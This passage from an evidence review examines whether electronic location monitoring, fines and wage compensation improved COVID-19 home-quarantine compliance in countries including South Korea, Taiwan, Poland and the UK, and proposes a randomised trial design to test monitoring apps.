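Here x is 0 up to 5 April and 1 afterwards, so e to the power β₁ is the ratio of breaches after the change to breaches before it. If the heavier penalties had halved breaches, the ratio would have been 0.5. The daily rate did not change detectably (P = 0.99). A P-value this high means that, if the penalties had no effect, chance alone would almost always produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. The results were similar for Koreans (P = 0.91) and foreigners (P = 0.81).

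The study tested only the penalties. The app, twice-daily phone calls, surprise visits and compensation for lost wages were all in place before and after 5 April, so the result cannot show what would have happened without any of them.

The study is also weak evidence about the penalties, because its data cover only 15 days before the change and 66 days after it. If about 20,000 people a day were in quarantine during those first 15 days, the typical rate would have produced about 48 breaches, compared with about 400 afterwards. With so few early breaches, the study could easily have missed a fall of a quarter. The researchers wanted more data from the earlier period, but their conclusion that the sanctions "did not reduce" violations is firmer than the data support.

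Other changes in the same week also make the comparison harder. From 1 April everyone arriving from abroad had to quarantine and install the app, so the people in quarantine after 5 April were a different and more closely monitored group. If the fines deterred some people from breaking quarantine while the app caught more of those who still did, the two effects could have cancelled out in the records.

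Another possible explanation is that people who already expected an alarm to ring if they left home had little reason to care whether the fine was 3 million won or 10 million. In that case monitoring would have kept them at home, but the study can't distinguish this from the possibility that nearly everyone would have stayed in anyway.

### Low penalty rates in Taiwan and Singapore

Lo and colleagues count 720 penalties among 175,720 people in home quarantine in Taiwan, a rate of 0.41 per cent. The electronic fence was only one of many measures that could explain this low rate. Lin, Mullen and colleagues (2020), in *Reopening safely*, describe how local staff visited people when they reached home, brought a care package and then phoned once or twice a day. Volunteers helped arrange groceries and childcare, and the city collected rubbish from the door twice a week. People without paid leave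 received 1,000 Taiwan dollars a day, nearly 500 US dollars over the fortnight, but lost it if they broke quarantine. Breaking quarantine could also bring a fine of 3,300 to 33,000 US dollars.

Singapore achieved a similar rate years before most people had a smartphone. During the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a disease caused by a related coronavirus, 26 of 7,863 people (0.33 per cent) under home quarantine orders broke the rules, according to *Shortfalls in home quarantine for COVID-19 prevention* (Mbenge, Tlale and colleagues, 2020). Singapore also combined many measures. Auxiliary police officers delivered the orders, officers phoned twice a day, and people had to appear on a home camera when called. The state fined those who went out and supported those who lost income.

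The similar rates suggest that a low penalty rate does not require continuous phone tracking. They do not prove it, because SARS was more often fatal and may have frightened people into staying at home. Both figures also count only the people officials caught and chose to punish.

Penalties are also a poor measure of infections. By the end of June 2020, 150 travellers had tested positive during Taiwan's 14-day quarantine, or roughly one in every 1,200 people quarantined. If the 720 people penalised were as likely to be infected as everyone else, on average fewer than one of them would have had the virus. Even ten times as many breaches would have involved only about six infected people. Taiwan's low number of local cases is therefore poor evidence that the fence prevented breaches, because most people who went out could not have infected anyone.

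One infected person can still start a cluster of cases. Mbenge and colleagues describe a man who flew to Botswana from the United Kingdom on 22 March 2020 with only spoken instructions to quarantine. Friends collected him from the airport and held a welcome party. Nobody was checking on him, and two days later he travelled to a village 50 kilometres away without telling the local health team. Eight local cases followed. A location check would probably have detected the journey, but it could not have detected the party if it was held at his registered address. Official transport from the airport and a visit on the first day might have done more.

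### Pay and the legal duty to stay at home

Surveys can compare compensation with other influences, though they record only what people say they would do. In *Income assurances are a crucial factor in determining public compliance with self-isolation*, Bodas and Peleg (2020) asked Israeli adults whether they would stay in quarantine if the state compensated them for lost wages, and then whether they would if it did not. In late February 2020, 94 per cent of 563 people said they would with compensation, and under 57 per cent said they would without it. In March, when confirmed cases had risen from 5 to 677, the figures for a new sample of 511 people were 96 and 71 per cent.

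Most of those who no longer said yes without pay were unsure, and in March only about 7 per cent said they would refuse to quarantine. Everyone answered the question about paid quarantine first, which may have drawn attention to the money and widened the gap. The gap persisted as people got used to the pandemic. By January 2022, 81 per cent said they would comply with pay and 38 per cent without it, according to *Public conformism with health regulation is crumbling*.

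People's intentions are a poor guide to what they do. *Contact tracing is an imperfect tool for controlling COVID-19 transmission* cites UK survey results in which 70 per cent of people said they would isolate if they developed symptoms, but only 18.2 per cent of those who had symptoms reported isolating fully. Bodas and Peleg's percentages are therefore probably much too high as predictions of behaviour. The difference that pay made may be more reliable, since people presumably overstate their compliance with or without it.

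UK studies of reported behaviour also suggest that money affects whether people isolate. *Adherence to the test, trace, and isolate system in the UK* (Smith, Potts and colleagues, 2021) analysed 37 online surveys with about 2,000 people in each. Among those with symptoms, 42.5 per cent said they had not left home in the first ten days. People in financial hardship, those with dependent children and those working in key sectors were less likely to stay in. According to the BMJ's correction (2022), the researchers later found errors in how they had identified repeat respondents and classified social grade, but their reanalysis did not change the main findings.

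*Understanding adherence to self-isolation in the first phase of the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that full isolation was about 25 per cent in March and 18 per cent in August, before England introduced fines in September 2020. Part of the rise to 42.5 per cent comes from a more lenient definition, because the earlier surveys counted any outing since symptoms began as a breach, even one after the required period had ended. The rise alone therefore does not measure the effect of the fines.

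England provides better evidence about the law itself, because the duty to isolate ended on a known date. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) surveyed people who had tested positive. While isolation was a legal duty, the share who said they had complied fully fell from 86 per cent in May 2021 to 75 per cent in November, according to The National's *Quarter of adults in England ignore Covid self isolation order* (2021). It was 80 per cent in February 2022. The government removed the duty on 24 February but still advised people to isolate. Compliance fell to 64 per cent in early March, according to ONS's *Coronavirus and self-isolation after testing positive in England* (2022). Later in March it was 53 per cent.

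The fall from 80 to 64 per cent is the more reliable comparison, because ONS drew both samples from the contact-tracing database. The people in the early March survey had tested positive on or before the day the duty ended, so some spent part of their isolation under it. For the later survey ONS had to use a different database, and the end of contact tracing had probably changed who took a test. In both March surveys, fewer than one in five of the people interviewers tried to reach took part.

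These figures suggest that some people stay at home because of a legal duty, even when nobody tracks their phones. The effect is limited, though, since compliance fell by 11 points in six months under the same law. In late March, 98 per cent of people still agreed that following the advice was important, so lack of conviction does not explain the breaches. The most common reason for going out was outdoor exercise or recreation, which an app would flag in the same way as a visit to a crowded bar.

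### Poland's 82.5 million police visits

Poland's quarantine app was supposed to replace police visits, but AlgorithmWatch reported that police had visited people in quarantine more than 82.5 million times by late 2021. That is about 137,000 visits a day over some 20 months. If each visit took ten minutes including travel, they would have filled about 2,900 eight-hour shifts a day, or twice as many if officers went in pairs.

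The total does not separate visits to app users from visits to people who were exempt or had not installed the app, and it does not show how many people were out when the police called. It does show that the government never relied on the app alone, so whatever compliance Poland achieved cannot be credited to the app.

Sławomir Gadek, the user who was visited daily despite answering every request, called the app "mostly theater" and thought it worked because people felt watched. If so, even an unreliable app could deter people who believed it was reliable. But users who never received a request, or who read jokes online about fooling the app, would soon learn how little it checked. A government that relied on this effect would also have to hide how badly the app worked, which conflicts with being honest about how it monitors people.

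### Trials that tested something else

No trial or quasi-experiment published by late 2026 appears to have isolated the effect of electronic monitoring on people in quarantine. Governments used "trial" to mean a pilot that tested whether a system could run. South Australia's began with 50 residents returning from overseas, according to Executive Traveller's *Australia completes home quarantine trial for overseas arrivals*. The state monitored them through its app and had no comparison group.

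New Zealand could have compared different kinds of monitoring in its home quarantine pilot. In 2021 its Cabinet considered monitoring the travellers with an electronic bracelet, an app or random spot checks. The minister preferred the app, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Reconnecting New Zealanders with the World Self Isolation Pilot* (2021). The government chose 81 participants by ballot, and 79 completed the quarantine, according to the *Self Isolation Pilot Final Evaluation Report* (2022) from MBIE, the country's business ministry. If the ballot had also assigned people to the three kinds of monitoring, the pilot would have been a small randomised trial, though too small to detect rare breaches. Even if none of the 79 had gone out, the true breach rate could have been as high as about 4 per cent.

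*Location monitoring border arrivals self isolating under the medium risk pathway* (2021), from New Zealand's MBIE, also suggests ways to encourage compliance without tracking location: automated reminders, fines and withholding a traveller's vaccine pass until the end of quarantine. These would be natural alternatives to compare with an app, because a court deciding whether tracking is necessary needs to know how well milder measures work.

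Comparing countries does not show whether monitoring changes behaviour. *The Implications of Using Digital Technologies in the Management of COVID-19* credits South Korea's technology with effective management of the epidemic and reports criticism of Japan's as inefficient, but it relies on documents and does not measure how many people complied. Japan's quarantine app for travellers also tracked location and prompted video calls, and travellers signed a pledge accepting that the government could publish their names if they broke the rules. A difference in compliance between the two countries would therefore not show whether tracking or the fear of being named had caused it.

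#### Psychiatric patients on leave

The nearest comparison is a secure psychiatric service in south London that treats patients who have committed violent offences or might do so. After several patients absconded, one with a tragic outcome, the hospital began fitting GPS ankle devices to some patients on leave. Staff could set geofences around places the patient had to avoid or stay within. Patients normally had to consent, except high-risk patients on emergency transfers, according to *Legal and human rights issues in the use of electronic monitoring*.

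In *The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives*, Griffiths, Saunders and colleagues (2024) reviewed 32 studies of surveillance in psychiatric hospitals, two of which measured the effect of tracking devices. Tully and colleagues (2016) found no change in leave violations in the first year and fewer in the second. Patients also received more unescorted leave. Murphy and colleagues (2017) compared 96 patients who took leave during three months of 2010 with 121 who did so in the same months of 2011, after tracking began, and found no change in violations.

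These mixed results are weak evidence because both studies examined the same service and neither had an untracked control group over the same period. The hospital introduced the devices after an unusually bad period, so violations might have fallen anyway. Griffiths and colleagues rated the Tully study low quality and the Murphy study medium.

The increase in unescorted leave may be the more useful finding for quarantine. Tracking might not make patients more obedient but could still make staff willing to give them more freedom. Similarly, an app could be worthwhile if it allowed travellers to quarantine at home instead of in a guarded hotel, even if it changed nobody's behaviour. The comparison is limited because a patient on leave is usually outdoors, where GPS works well, and faces a return to the ward rather than a fine for breaking the rules.

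#### Monitoring in other randomised trials

Researchers have tested the effect of monitoring in randomised trials in other parts of health care. *Does Electronic Monitoring Influence Adherence to Medication?* reports a trial that gave 226 adults with type 2 diabetes their tablets in either electronic containers that monitored use or ordinary packaging. After eight weeks, the monitored group scored 0.4 points higher on an adherence scale from 5 to 25, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

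*Effect of Wearing a Novel Electronic Wearable Device on Hand Hygiene Compliance* reports a larger trial of a device that gave health workers feedback on how they cleaned their hands. Groups of workers began wearing it at different times, in a random order (a stepped-wedge design). The device did not make them clean their hands more often, although they did it more thoroughly. Compliance fell from 73.5 per cent in the first month to 56.6 per cent in the last. The researchers suspected that staff had behaved unusually well when observers first arrived and then got used to them.

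Neither trial shows how a quarantine app would affect behaviour, because the participants did not face fines. But people might not get used to being watched within a two-week quarantine, so any effect of observation could last for a larger share of the monitoring period than it did among the health workers.

### Whether tracking keeps people from being tested

Infected people can avoid tracking by staying away from the doctor, because without a test they do not appear on a list. Moscow's Social Monitoring app was not limited to confirmed patients, so calling a doctor about a cough could lead to fines. Human Rights Watch warned that this could discourage people from seeking tests or care, but gave no figures. The risk is smaller for travellers, because border officials already know who they are.

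Lucas, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Engagement and adherence trade-offs for SARS-CoV-2 contact tracing*, used a computer model to explore what this could mean for an epidemic. Each simulation began with 20 infected people, and the researchers counted how often it grew into a large outbreak of more than 2,000 cases. They assumed that stricter enforcement would make more people stay at home when asked but fewer report their symptoms. With tracers reaching 60 per cent of the people each case infected, the results included these:

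| Report symptoms | Stay at home when asked | Risk of a large outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 6% |
| 50% | 70% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 70% | 6% |
| 10% | 30% | 7% |

The risk would fall by three-quarters if enforcement persuaded many more people to stay at home and put few off reporting, but the gain would disappear if it put most people off. The researchers said they had no data on which was more realistic. They also assumed that legal penalties make people stay at home, though they acknowledged that the evidence for this was not strong. They recommended economic support, which should help people stay at home without discouraging them from reporting.

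The best-documented attempt to overcome such fears was in Seoul. When an outbreak began in Itaewon nightclubs in May 2020, the press reported that some were gay clubs, and officials worried that visitors would avoid testing for fear of being identified. From 11 May the city let people get tested by giving only a phone number. According to Jo's *Itaewon Club Cluster Infection Testing Surge*, daily tests rose from 3,496 on 10 May to 6,544 on the 11th and 8,343 on the 12th, and the city linked the increase to anonymity.

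Anonymity probably explains little of that increase. Kang, Ham and colleagues (2020) report in *Coronavirus Disease Exposure and Spread from Nightclubs, South Korea* that only 1,627 of the 41,612 tests by 25 May, or 3.9 per cent, were anonymous. Even if all of them had taken place on 11 and 12 May, they would account for only about a fifth of the extra tests on those days. Officials had also texted 57,536 people who had been near the clubs to recommend a test, and the outbreak was in the news. The offer of anonymity may still have reassured some people who then gave their names. One anonymous test was positive, so the scheme found at least one case that might otherwise have been missed. The fear in Seoul was mainly of being identified as gay, which is different from a fear of location tracking during isolation.

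Interviews show that fear of the authorities puts some people off testing. In *Attitudes, perceptions, and preferences towards SARS CoV-2 testing and vaccination*, a resident of New York public housing said that some people avoided tests because they did not want "to feel that they are being traced". Nwachuku, Arikpo and Agbor (2025), in *Factors influencing uptake of diagnostic test interventions for SARS-CoV-2*, found two American studies in which people feared that a test would expose their immigration status, as well as wider worries about losing income. *Factors influencing the rollout and uptake of COVID-19 rapid diagnostic testing* reports fear of quarantine itself in six African countries, where one person compared it to "being sent to hell".

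Studies of this kind can show that a fear exists but not how many people act on it. They also rarely separate fear of tracking from fear of losing wages or being confined. In the UK, where the government did not track the phones of people in isolation, only 18 per cent of respondents with symptoms in Smith and colleagues' surveys requested a test. Testing can therefore be low without tracking, and nobody has measured how much tracking would reduce it further.

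### A study that could settle the question

A government could test whether a monitoring app changes behaviour by randomly assigning people entering home quarantine to two groups. Both would receive a daily phone call, the same support and pay, and the same warning about fines, but only one would have the app. Members of a household would be in the same group because they would notice each other's phones.

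Officers would measure the outcome by visiting each person once, unannounced and at a random time, without knowing which group the person was in. Using the app's data instead would again confuse better detection with worse behaviour. A visit would also catch someone who had gone out and left their phone behind. The visits might deter people from going out too, but in both groups.

The number of visits needed depends mostly on how often people go out. If a share p₁ of people without the app are out when an officer calls, and a share p₂ of those with it, each group needs about

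n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.84 gives the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Suppose that the app halves the share of people who are out:

| Out without the app | Out with the app | Visits per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 0.016% | 0.008% | 294,000 |

The first row is close to what Israeli police found in spot checks, when about one phone in eight was away from its registered address. The last row uses South Korea's recorded breach rate and would require an impossible number of visits. But if breaches were that rare without an app, the app would have little to prevent.

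People who are at home but do not answer the door would make a difference between the groups harder to detect. If 5 per cent of them failed to answer in both groups, the comparison in the first row would need about 740 visits per group instead of 430. Officers could reduce the problem by returning ten minutes later.

A government that wanted everyone to use the app eventually could introduce it region by region in random order, as in the hand hygiene trial. South Korea's uneven take-up in March 2020 might have worked as such a trial if the ministry had chosen the order of regions at random and sent officers to visit people both with and without the app.

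Researchers need a separate study to measure whether monitoring deters people from getting tested, because people who avoid tests never enter quarantine or isolation and so cannot be assigned to a group. Health authorities could instead randomise districts, announcing in some that people who test positive will receive phone calls and in others that they will have to install a tracking app. Researchers would then compare the share of residents with symptoms who got tested, using a household survey to estimate how many had symptoms. The survey should not ask for names, because people who avoid tests for fear of the authorities may also avoid official surveys.
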